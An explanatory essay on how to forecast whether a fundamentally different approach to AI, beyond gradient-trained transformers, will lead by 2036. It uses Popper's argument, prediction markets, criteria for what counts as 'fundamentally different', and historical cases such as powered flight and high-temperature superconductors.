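# How likely is a fundamentally different approach to machine intelligence? Forecasting a discovery that has no precedent

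## What the question asks and why ordinary forecasting does not settle it

Nearly all of today's strongest artificial intelligence systems share one approach, meaning what a system consists of, how it learns and what it learns from. Developers build large neural networks, mostly of a design called the transformer, and train them on enormous amounts of human writing with a procedure called gradient descent. Researchers disagree about whether a fundamentally different approach will one day take the lead. It is hard to put a probability on this because the discovery may resemble nothing before it and nobody can say what it would look like. The question also needs dates to be usable: how likely is it that someone will find such an approach between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036?

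### How current systems work

A neural network is a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a setting called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. What the network can do depends on its weights, and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has hundreds of billions of them. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets them, starting from random values. It measures how wrong the network's output is on a batch of examples, uses calculus to work out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves every weight a tiny step in that direction. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this correction many times is called gradient descent.

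The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is one design for such a network. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer the network computes how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in text from much of the internet and many books. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, traces much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to rewards for results that a program can check automatically, such as working code or a mathematical proof. Most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, and its weights stay fixed once training ends.

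Neural networks are an old idea that was out of favour for a long time. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a small network that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, for instance, and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements, which left out whatever the doctors knew but could not put into words. Neural networks regained favour in 2012, when a network called AlexNet showed what more data and computing power could do. Even then the next step was not obvious. Transformer recounts that Google focused mainly on reinforcement learning before 2017, and that OpenAI, rather than Google, worked out how to scale transformers up and sell them.

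### Whether it exists, whether anyone will find it, whether anyone needs it

Arguments about a new approach tend to run three questions together, and evidence on one of them often gets used to answer another.

The usual evidence that a different approach exists is the human brain, a working example that shows such an approach is possible before anyone can build it. A learner driver in Florida must log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, while the driving model of Waymo, the driverless-car company, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the learner also has years of experience seeing and moving and a long evolutionary history, but the gap is still very large. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) uses the brain to make rough estimates of what machine learning requires. If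 a brain can do a task, then about 10^15 operations per second should be enough to run a network that does it, and about 10^24 operations should be enough to train one. The learning algorithm should be much smaller than 100 megabytes, since the human genome has to hold it. Developers already had the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, so by this estimate what they lacked was the algorithm. But a brain is itself a network of neurons, so it is better evidence for another way of learning than for intelligence without a neural network.

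The ten-year window is about whether anyone will find the approach, which is a separate question from whether it exists. An approach can be possible for centuries without anyone thinking of it. Its discovery depends on who is looking, where they look, and luck.

Whether anyone needs a fundamentally different approach depends on how far the present one can go, and leading researchers disagree about that. The present approach is still improving. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. The previous record was 169, and they reported that the new score was above the trend. The evaluation organisation METR measures models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. It revised its chart of these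 task lengths in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on coverage in The Information, says the best models now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can do little to check this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

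All three measurements favour tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Models do less well on other tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer to whether the models could replace its staff was "not yet". Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that performance on real research work is falling further behind the benchmark trends each month. The results so far are consistent with the view that more of the same training will close the gap, so no new approach is needed, but also with the view that judgment requires a different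 kind of learning.

Forecasting whether a new approach will be discovered is different from judging whether one is needed. The recurrent networks that handled text before 2017 were still improving when the transformer displaced them, so a new approach can replace an old one simply because it works better or costs less. An approach that everyone agrees is necessary can also stay undiscovered for decades.

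### How forecasters usually work

Suppose a household wants to know the chance that its boiler will fail for good within ten years. A forecaster would look up what happened to other boilers of the same make and age. These boilers are the reference class, the past cases used to make the estimate. If 40 in 100 of them failed within ten years, then 40% is the prior, the probability to hold before looking at this boiler. The forecaster might also use the hazard rate, which is the chance that the boiler fails in the next year if it has lasted until now. If the hazard rate *h* stays the same from year to year, the chance of failure within ten years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^10, so a rate of 5% a year also gives about 40%. A trend, such as repair bills that rise every winter, can be a reason to go above the prior.

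Each of these tools has a record to draw on for the boiler, but the records are thin or missing for an approach that nobody has thought of.

Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and ask how often such events occur. The leading approach to artificial intelligence has changed only a handful of times, and it is arguable whether the return of neural networks after 2012 was a discovery or the revival of an idea from the 1950s. A forecaster can widen the class to inventions in general, or to scientific revolutions, but each choice gives a different frequency, and a fundamentally different approach is by definition unlike the cases in the class. Until someone settles that choice, forecasters have no frequency to use as a prior.

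The hazard-rate formula still works, but nobody knows what rate to use. A rate of 0.1% a year gives a chance of about 1% over the ten years to the end of 2036, a rate of 1% gives about 10%, and a rate of 5% gives about 40%. Failure records from thousands of boilers would quickly show which of those rates was right, but the history of one research field gives little evidence for choosing among them. Nor is it clear whether the rate should rise or fall over time. More researchers and better computers should raise it, but if people try the easiest ideas first, it should fall with each year that passes without success.

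Trends are the most tempting of the four because artificial intelligence has so many. Erdil defends extrapolation for tasks that systems can already do at some minimal level, then lists cases where people pushed it further. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far the field had moved toward human-level ability in twenty years, and extrapolated that the rest would take a century or more. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, just as deep learning was making that false. A 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do had no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation. In each case the forecaster judged the approach of the day and assumed that the next one would be a better version of it.

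A score of 174 on Epoch's index measures how capable transformers have become, which bears on whether anyone needs a replacement. But nobody has data on how close researchers are to an approach that nobody has described, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

### Popper's argument, and the reply to it

Karl Popper held that the difficulty goes deeper than missing data. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could predict its course. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, sets out the argument from Popper's preface. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that no one can predict the future course of history, that no scientific theory of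 historical development can support such predictions, and that historicism therefore fails.

The argument depends on the claim about knowledge, which Popper defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 could have described the internet and how it works, that knowledge would have existed in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He offered one in a book he did not publish until 1982, arguing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, so it cannot serve as a law.

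A forecaster cannot reason from a description of the approach that someone might find by 2036, because anyone who could describe it fully enough would already have discovered it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but that does not show that people will learn anything new. The objection seems right, so Popper's argument gives no reason to expect a new approach to arrive. Long experience of surprises in science gives some reason, but that is ordinary evidence, and people can dispute how far it applies.

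The same article mentions a second reply, that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. This example helps less here because those people knew they were hoping for moving pictures at a distance, whereas a fundamentally different approach to machine intelligence has no such outline yet.

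A better reply is to forecast how often discoveries happen without forecasting their content, as an insurer can estimate roughly how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, accepts most of Popper's pessimism about predicting the content of future science, but sees no inherent problem in predicting that a discovery will be made. He also describes a trade-off between detail and security. Someone who guesses that a tree is 25 feet tall can be surer that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and surer still of a wider range. The forecast "Some new approach will take the lead by the end of 2036" has almost no detail. If such discoveries came at a steady rate of one in fifty years, a forecaster could put the chance of one within ten years at about 18% without knowing anything about what it would be.

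There is some evidence that discoveries can come at a regular rate even when each one is a surprise. Outsiders could not have listed in advance the improvements behind each new model on Epoch's index, yet the scores rose steadily enough for Epoch to draw a trend and notice when Claude Fable 5.2 scored above it. But that trend averages over many small improvements, which makes it much easier to predict than the date of one large discovery.

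Erdil estimated the chance of a large discovery without describing its content. He asked how much computing it would take to stumble on learning algorithms that beat the brain's. His upper limit was 10^45 operations, a bound on what evolution could have used. His lower limit was what developers had already used, somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30. He spread the probability evenly over every factor of ten between the limits and expected the total used to grow a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that growth covers three of the fifteen remaining factors of ten, or 20%, which he halved to allow for errors in the model. Starting from 10^26, it would cover three of nineteen, or about 16% before halving. The result depends almost entirely on the even spread, which reflects ignorance more than knowledge. His target also differs from this report's, since an algorithm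 that beats the brain's might still train a neural network by gradient descent. Still, readers can inspect his assumptions and dispute the result, and Popper's argument does not apply because the estimate does not predict what the algorithms would be.

Rescher points out that geologists can estimate how much oil remains to be found because they know the size of the earth, but nobody knows how much knowledge remains. Popper thought that long-range prophecy worked only for isolated and repetitive systems such as the planets, and research is neither. But he accepted conditional predictions, and a rate is best understood as a prediction that if the search continues much as it has, discoveries of this kind should occur about as often as before. Any probability for the years to the end of 2036 depends on some version of that condition, because without it a forecaster has no grounds for preferring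 1% to 40%.

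## Stating in advance what would count as a fundamentally different approach

A 10% forecast that a fundamentally different approach will appear by the end of 2036 is not very informative unless other people can check then whether it happened. Two people could agree on every technical fact about that year's leading system and still disagree about whether it is a new kind of machine or a transformer with some parts swapped. They need to settle what counts as fundamentally different beforehand, while neither knows which answer would suit them.

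### A family tree of advances

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a way to sort possible changes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He lists the landmarks on the road to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots that learn from human feedback in 2022, and models that write out their reasoning in 2024. He treats the list as an evolutionary tree, in which today's chatbots all share a recent common ancestor and other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron are distant relatives. People often say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person in every area, needs a "new paradigm". Alexander measures how new it would have to be by asking which ancestor AGI would share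 with today's models.

A new branch could split from this tree at three points. If it splits after deep learning but before the transformer, the change is architecture-level, and the leading system is no longer a transformer but is still a neural network that learns by gradient descent. If it splits further back, the change is learning-level, and the leading systems are still neural networks but learn in a fundamentally different way. If it shares no ancestor with neural networks, the change is foundation-level. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He also places two well-known sceptics on the tree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects a system within deep learning that is not a language model, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else.

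The tree is only a rough guide because it orders advances by date, and a later advance does not always depend on an earlier one. For example, someone could replace gradient descent but keep the transformer. The tree also leaves out what a system learns from, which is part of an approach too. So it is better to classify a new system by the deepest thing that has changed than by the year its branch began.

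### Published, working, recognised, leading

"Discovered by 2036" could refer to any of four dates: when someone publishes the idea, when it first works at small scale, when researchers recognise that it matters, and when the strongest general systems begin to use it.

For the transformer, the first two dates are both 2017. Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech researcher who was working on translation software at the time, told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that it was obviously useful right away because it improved translation by a sizable amount. He did not foresee how much it would matter to the rest of machine learning. By November 2019 transformers dominated language modelling enough for Merity (2019) to complain that the field was obsessed with them. ChatGPT, the first big commercial success, came in 2022. The transformer therefore took two years to lead if leading means winning research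 benchmarks, and five if it means running the products people use. The starting date is also debatable, since the lecture slides *Attention & Transformers* trace attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to a 2014 translation paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio.

Deep learning took much longer, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to AlexNet in 2012. Even then, neural networks did not immediately lead in every field. The same slides show that in 2014 an older statistical program scored 33.3 on a standard English-to-French translation test, and researchers had to combine five neural networks to reach 34.8.

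Two cases are too few to give a typical delay, but they show how much the choice of date matters. If a new idea takes five years after publication to become the leading approach, someone has to publish it by the end of 2031 for it to lead by the end of 2036. If it takes 45 years, as deep learning did, the approach that leads in 2036 was published around 1991. The forecast that something nobody had published by 2026 will lead must therefore have a lower probability than the forecast that something new will lead.

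Alexander expects the delay to be shorter next time. He argues that scaling up took most of the five years before ChatGPT, and that the large laboratories now have the computers. Rush gave reasons in 2022 to expect the opposite. Laboratories that train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid risky design changes, and chipmakers build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes anything else harder to try. Both could be right about different ideas. An idea that runs well on existing chips could take over within a year or two, while one that needs new hardware could take much longer.

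### Three statements for the end of 2036

The best date to forecast is when an approach takes the lead, because that is the easiest to check. The date an approach gains recognition is a matter of opinion, and nobody can say which of this year's papers contains the important idea until much later.

In the statements below, "the leading system" means the general-purpose AI system with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2036. Forecasters should name three judges now. The judges will pick the nearest substitute if Epoch no longer publishes the index, and will classify the leading system if its developer keeps the design secret. A system with several parts is classified by the part that does most of the reasoning and planning. That rule comes from *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

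- **Architecture-level:** The leading system is a neural network that learned by gradient descent. But either attention layers hold less than half of the weights that combine information from different parts of the input, or the network learned mainly by predicting compressed summaries of its data instead of the data.
- **Learning-level:** The leading system is a neural network. But either something other than gradient descent set most of its weights, or its developer trained it without any human-made text, images or recordings.
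- **Foundation-level:** The leading system is not a neural network.

If a system fits more than one statement, only the deepest level counts, so a forecaster can add the three probabilities. The judges should also record whether anyone had published the central idea by the end of 2026. An architecture-level change is the hardest to call "fundamentally different", since the system would still be a neural network that learns in the usual way. It is also probably the most likely of the three, so a single probability for all of them would mostly reflect the chance of the least interesting one.

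### Where the current candidates fall

Reasoning models, the most recent landmark on Alexander's tree, do not qualify at any level. Before answering, such a model writes out intermediate steps as tokens and reads them back as input, which gives it more computation to spend on a hard problem. It is still a transformer, and gradient descent still sets its weights. But reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of its training, so the learning-level statement requires a complete absence of human-made data. If it required only half of training to do without such data, today's approach could gradually meet the requirement without anyone having discovered anything.

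State-space models and their relatives change how a network handles long inputs. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and the model has to store an entry for each token it has read. Sebastian Raschka's *Hybrid attention* explains that a recurrent layer such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet instead carries a state of fixed size. Each new token updates this running summary, and the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets. The summary loses detail, so hybrid models keep some attention layers, which can still look up individual tokens, and use recurrent layers for the rest.

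Hybrids are already common among models whose weights anyone can download. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists recent ones from Qwen, Kimi, Nvidia and IBM. It also describes Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights that allows an unusually clean comparison because it is almost identical to the earlier Olmo 3 except that it has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Its pretraining was about twice as efficient. In the team's scaling experiments, this mixture did best, a purely recurrent network came second and a standard transformer third, and the gaps held as the models grew. However, the two designs that used Mamba-2 layers did worse than the transformer, so the advantage depends on the choice of recurrent layer. After later training, Olmo Hybrid was better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning, and immature software made its reinforcement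 learning more expensive.

If a purely recurrent model took the lead, that would clearly be an architecture-level change. The post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* argues that such models keep up at small and medium sizes but seem to fall behind at the largest. Its main evidence is that its author knows of no leading model that uses recurrence without attention. This is weak evidence because leading developers publish little about their designs.

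Hybrids are harder to classify. Manifold's question about the first AGI sensibly counts a hybrid as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens. But it counts "linear attention" as attention and recurrence as something else, and Gated DeltaNet fits both descriptions. Interconnects calls it a recurrent module, while Raschka groups it with linear attention. So Olmo Hybrid, which uses Gated DeltaNet, could be a transformer or not depending on which name the judge prefers. In the statements above, a layer counts as attention only if it keeps earlier tokens individually available, not if it compresses them into a fixed-size state. By that definition, Olmo Hybrid would be an architecture-level change if it led.

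The Interconnects post puts the chance that one of the three leading closed models already uses recurrent layers at about even, though it calls this a total guess. If one does, an architecture-level change may have happened before the ten-year window opens. The judges should therefore also classify the leading system at the end of 2026, as far as they can, so that nobody later counts a feature it already had as a change.

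LeCun proposes a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA network turns its input into a summary that leaves out unnecessary detail, then predicts the summary of what is missing or comes next, rather than the tokens or pixels themselves. It can learn that a tree will still be there without predicting the position of every leaf. LeCun wants to pair this with a system that acts, observes the consequences and uses the predictions to plan. The publication Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

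A developer could build JEPA out of transformer layers. If the statement referred only to attention, such a system would not count as a change, even if LeCun had turned out to be right about almost everything. The clause about compressed summaries covers this case. It seems to fit better at the architecture level than at the learning level because, although it concerns what the network learns to predict, JEPA still applies gradient descent to recorded data.

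David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants to stop using human data. His AlphaZero learned several games by trial and error, without examples of human play, and beat the specialised programs for them, including the chess engine Stockfish. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach general intelligence the same way, with the model gaining its knowledge through trial and error instead of using it to refine what it learned from text. This would be a learning-level change even if the network were a transformer trained by gradient descent. The approach is harder to apply outside games, because most situations there have no clear winner. Transformer notes that AlphaZero's chess knowledge would not carry over to another field, though its method of learning might.

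Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Unreasonable Labs, thinks a language model can only recombine what it has stored, because its weights are fixed after training. He wants to add a structured set of concepts that the system can keep changing, somewhat as people do when they form a new idea. Such a system is a foundation-level change only if the symbolic part takes over the reasoning. If the language model still does most of the reasoning and the symbolic part checks or organises the results, the system does not qualify at any level. So far there is little evidence that this approach produces a difference in kind. Cao's company reported that its system had designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but when two journalists at Transformer gave the problem to Claude Opus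 4.8, the result looked similar to their untrained eyes.

Pathway, another company, describes its models as "post-transformer". Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are badly suited to handling time and learning from experience, and that writing out reasoning in words is not the best way to reason. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's alternative, a model that reads worked examples one at a time and updates a memory, *S*ₜ = *U*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *D*ₜ), where *D*ₜ is the latest example and *U* is a function fixed during training. To answer a question, the model uses this memory to repeatedly transform an internal state, *H*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*(*H*ᵣ, *S*), and turns only the final state into an answer, so the intermediate steps don't have to be put into words.

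Pathway's model, which has 150 million weights, solved 118 of 400 public puzzles (29.5%) from ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a visual rule from a few examples. It cost about $0.0007 a puzzle. A small OpenAI model scored 34.2% at $0.04 a puzzle, though a later price cut reduced the difference in cost to about elevenfold. But when Pathway's model had to sort bars by length after seeing only short examples, it was nearly perfect with five bars and got only one answer in 24 right with eight. If it became the leading model, it would count as an architecture-level change, because it relies on recurrent memory and its weights do not change when it meets a new task. However, the company keeps the exact update rules secret, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

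A forecaster also needs to decide in advance whether continual learning, another of Pathway's aims, would count as fundamentally different. A model with this ability would keep changing its weights after release, learning from its work as an employee does. Under the statements above, this would not count if the model still learned by gradient descent on human-made data, because it would be the same procedure run for longer. Someone who thinks fixed weights are the main defect of today's systems could reasonably decide otherwise, and would then give the learning level a noticeably higher probability.

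### Questions people have already asked

Forecasting sites have several questions about a change of approach, and most of them show how hard such a question is to write. Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* is "fuzzy" by its own description. It requires a significant advance that is "different in some way", on the order of a nearly unlimited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or an interface for autonomous agents. Neither example requires a change in how a network works or learns. In July 2025 the prices implied about a 95% chance of a new paradigm before 2028, which is unsurprising given such a loose standard. Traders suggested that the new paradigm might mean fewer hallucinations, models that reason without words, or models that update continuously.

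The best-known attempt is a wager between Rush and Jonathan Frankle of Harvard. It dates from about March 2022, when Rush created *transformers-bet*, the code for the wager's website. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side because he was impressed by S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. Within months he told Potts that he expected to lose.

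Frankle is ahead on the public evidence. Traders on Manifold gave his side a 56% chance in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of bets, has a nearly identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (Aldred and elifland, 2024). Its forecast was much higher, rising from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% by late 2025, though only 19 people had taken part.

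A gap of more than 30 points on almost the same question probably has several causes, likely including the small number of forecasters and the vagueness of "Transformer-like." One trader reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, and said Rush would count them as transformers if the experts were transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids, which Rush's answer does not cover. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine a whole output in steps, Rush was unsure whether one built from transformer blocks would count and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

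More detailed criteria help, but they do not end the arguments. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires, by the end of 2026, a design that differs meaningfully from a transformer that writes one token after another, is much better in some important respect, and is roughly as good at most other tasks. The market stood at 28% in May 2026. One automated trader put the chance at 75% on the grounds that Mamba-3, a new state-space model, met all three conditions, but another trader disputed this. Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters* uses an exact threshold for the best system at the end of 2029, but developers seldom publish the parameter counts that would settle it. Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027* is more practical because it uses a public leaderboard to decide which model leads and the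 developer's documents to decide whether that model is a diffusion model.

For the deeper levels, the nearest thing to a forecast is another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* The median answer from 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was about 85%, so a minority gave much lower figures. In February 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance that the first AGI would be a transformer at only 44%. The two groups are different and the Manifold market is small, but together the figures suggest that people consider a new architecture much more likely than a departure from deep learning.

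Barnett's question does not imply a 5% chance of such a departure by 2036. Deep learning could produce the first AGI in 2030 and be overtaken by another approach in 2034. The leading approach could also change by 2036 even if nobody builds AGI before 2037.

### How careful wording can still fail

Forecasts are sometimes decided by a question's wording instead of its substance. Prediction-market traders have a word, "rulescuck", which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* defines as someone who loses an otherwise prescient bet on a technicality. A threshold such as half of the mixing weights invites such losses, since a model at 49% would hardly differ from one at 51%. But without a threshold, the definition can shift. Developers can replace attention layers a few at a time over ten years and still call the result a transformer, and a forecaster who predicted no change will be tempted to agree.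 It seems better to accept an arbitrary threshold and publish it early.

Novelty is also hard to judge in hindsight. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the 2014 attention paper, calls the transformer the culmination of three decades of best practice and is surprised that people are surprised by how well it works. Zachary Lipton suspects that a similarly massive effort on a recurrent network might have achieved similar results. In 2019, Merity trained an old-fashioned recurrent network with a single attention component on one desktop machine and got fairly close to the best results on a standard text-prediction test. He wanted to show that the field might have developed differently.

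If experts can describe the transformer as a combination of known parts, they will probably be able to say the same of whatever leads in 2036, because people can find precursors to any successful idea in hindsight. A panel asked whether the new approach was "truly novel" would face the same argument. The three statements avoid it by referring to what the system consists of and how it learned, which the judges can check without agreeing on how original it was.

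The foundation-level statement describes its subject only by what it is not, and better drafting cannot fix this. Manifold's *If AI has an okay outcome because of a new paradigm* has the same weakness, since it defines a new paradigm as any paradigm other than deep learning. Such a definition works well enough for judging one finished system. It is much less useful for forecasting, because it covers everything from a revival of hand-written rules to machines nobody has imagined, and these have nothing in common that a forecaster could study or count. The boundary can also be unclear. A detailed simulation of a human brain would be a network of neurons, so it would count as a learning-level change if it took the lead, even though it would resemble today's systems less than many symbolic programs do. A future machine might also have no clear division between its parts, its learning and its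 data, and judges would then have to apply categories from 2026 that do not fit it.

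## Checking whether anything points the way to the discovery

After stating the event, a forecaster should ask what the people searching for it have to go on. Rescuers who know which valley a hiker is in will probably find her sooner than rescuers who know only that she is somewhere in the Alps. Researchers looking for a discovery can be in any of these positions:

- **Existence proof:** They have a working example, so they know the thing is possible but not how to build it.
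- **Theory of the target:** They know what the thing must do or contain, so they can recognise it and list what is missing.
- **Measure of progress:** They have a number, such as a temperature or a test score, that rises as they get closer, or seems to.
- **No guidance:** They cannot describe the thing, and may not be looking for it. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes was measuring how well very cold mercury conducts electricity when he found that its resistance had vanished. Nobody had predicted superconductivity.

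Researchers often have more than one kind of guidance. A forecaster needs to know whether, taken together, it gives them a known target, meaning a description good enough to recognise the discovery and to tell whether they are getting closer to it. The forecaster also needs to know whether they have a directional signal, meaning evidence about which line of work is nearer to the discovery. The history of flight shows that an existence proof alone provides neither.

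### Powered flight

Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but for centuries inventors copied their most visible feature, flapping wings. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a machine that separated the two jobs of a bird's wing, using a fixed wing to hold it up and another device to push it forward. Another century of work followed, and when the Wright brothers began, experts still disagreed about how a buzzard could soar without moving its wings.

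The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew two years later, and Wilbur said in a 1908 speech that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights flew, Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, and a New York Times editorial suggested that success might take between one million and ten million years.

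In late 1901, after Wilbur's prediction, the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes in it. They could now find out which of two wings lifted better without building a glider for each. A forecaster could not have given a date from the example of birds alone, but the wind tunnel results, and then the much better glider of 1902, were good reason to expect a flight soon.

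### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists knew from precise measurements of atomic masses that nuclei held about a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosive. But Rutherford had reason to doubt that anyone could use it, because physicists had to fire charged particles at the nuclei to release any of it, and nearly all of the particles missed.

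Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and so on.

Szilard now had a theory of the target. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, then one neutron becomes *k*^*n* after *n* rounds, so the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. But he did not know which element to use. He patented the idea in 1934 and spent years on candidates such as beryllium and indium, which do not work. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no longer any need to keep it. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann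 found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and in January Szilard told the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

In 1939, Enrico Fermi still called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. He then led the team that built the first reactor. The team stacked trial piles of uranium and graphite and calculated *k* for each. The value of *k* was about 0.87 for the first pile, in 1941, and just above 1 for the pile that ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

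The search took nine years. For the first five, Szilard could have recognised a solution but had no sign of where to find it. Fermi's team spent the last four trying to raise a number to a known target. Szilard's foresight also depended on a recent discovery, the neutron. Someone speculating about atomic power in 1839 would have had nothing comparable to reason from, which is much of what Popper had in mind.

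### High-temperature superconductors

Superconductors carry current without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The obvious measure of progress was the highest temperature at which any material superconducted. That record rose from about 4 K (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to about 23 K in 1973, then stayed there for thirteen years. A successful theory from 1957 explained how electrons pair up in ordinary superconductors, and many physicists concluded from it that the limit was around 30 K.

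In 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, began looking for superconductivity in metal oxides, most of which conduct electricity badly or not at all. Bernd Matthias, who had found hundreds of superconductors, had advised colleagues to stay away from oxygen. Bednorz and Müller were following a hunch about how electrons distort certain crystals. In 1986 they reported that a compound of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen began to lose its resistance at about 30 K. Early in 1987 other researchers replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K. Physicists still disagree about whether the distortions have anything to do with why these compounds superconduct.

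A forecaster who had extended the trend from 1911 to 1973, about 0.3 K a year, would have predicted roughly 27 K for 1987. Grace (2015), who collected cases of abrupt technological progress, put the jump at about 150 years of progress. The record accurately measured what researchers had achieved, but it contained no hint that they should try oxides. People also took the theory, which was right about the materials it described, as a limit on other materials. Physicists still have no agreed theory of why the oxides superconduct.

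The search changed completely once one oxide had worked. Laboratories everywhere knew what to vary, and the record tripled in about a year.

### What these cases can and cannot support

In all three cases, the long and unpredictable part came before researchers had a good signal of which direction to take. Once they had one, success took about two years for flight, four for the reactor and one for the jump to 93 K in superconductors. Experts judged badly just before the change, and Wilbur Wright and Fermi were pessimistic about things they would soon do themselves. So if experts in 2026 say they see no sign of a fundamentally different approach to machine intelligence, that is weaker evidence against one arriving by 2036 than it sounds.

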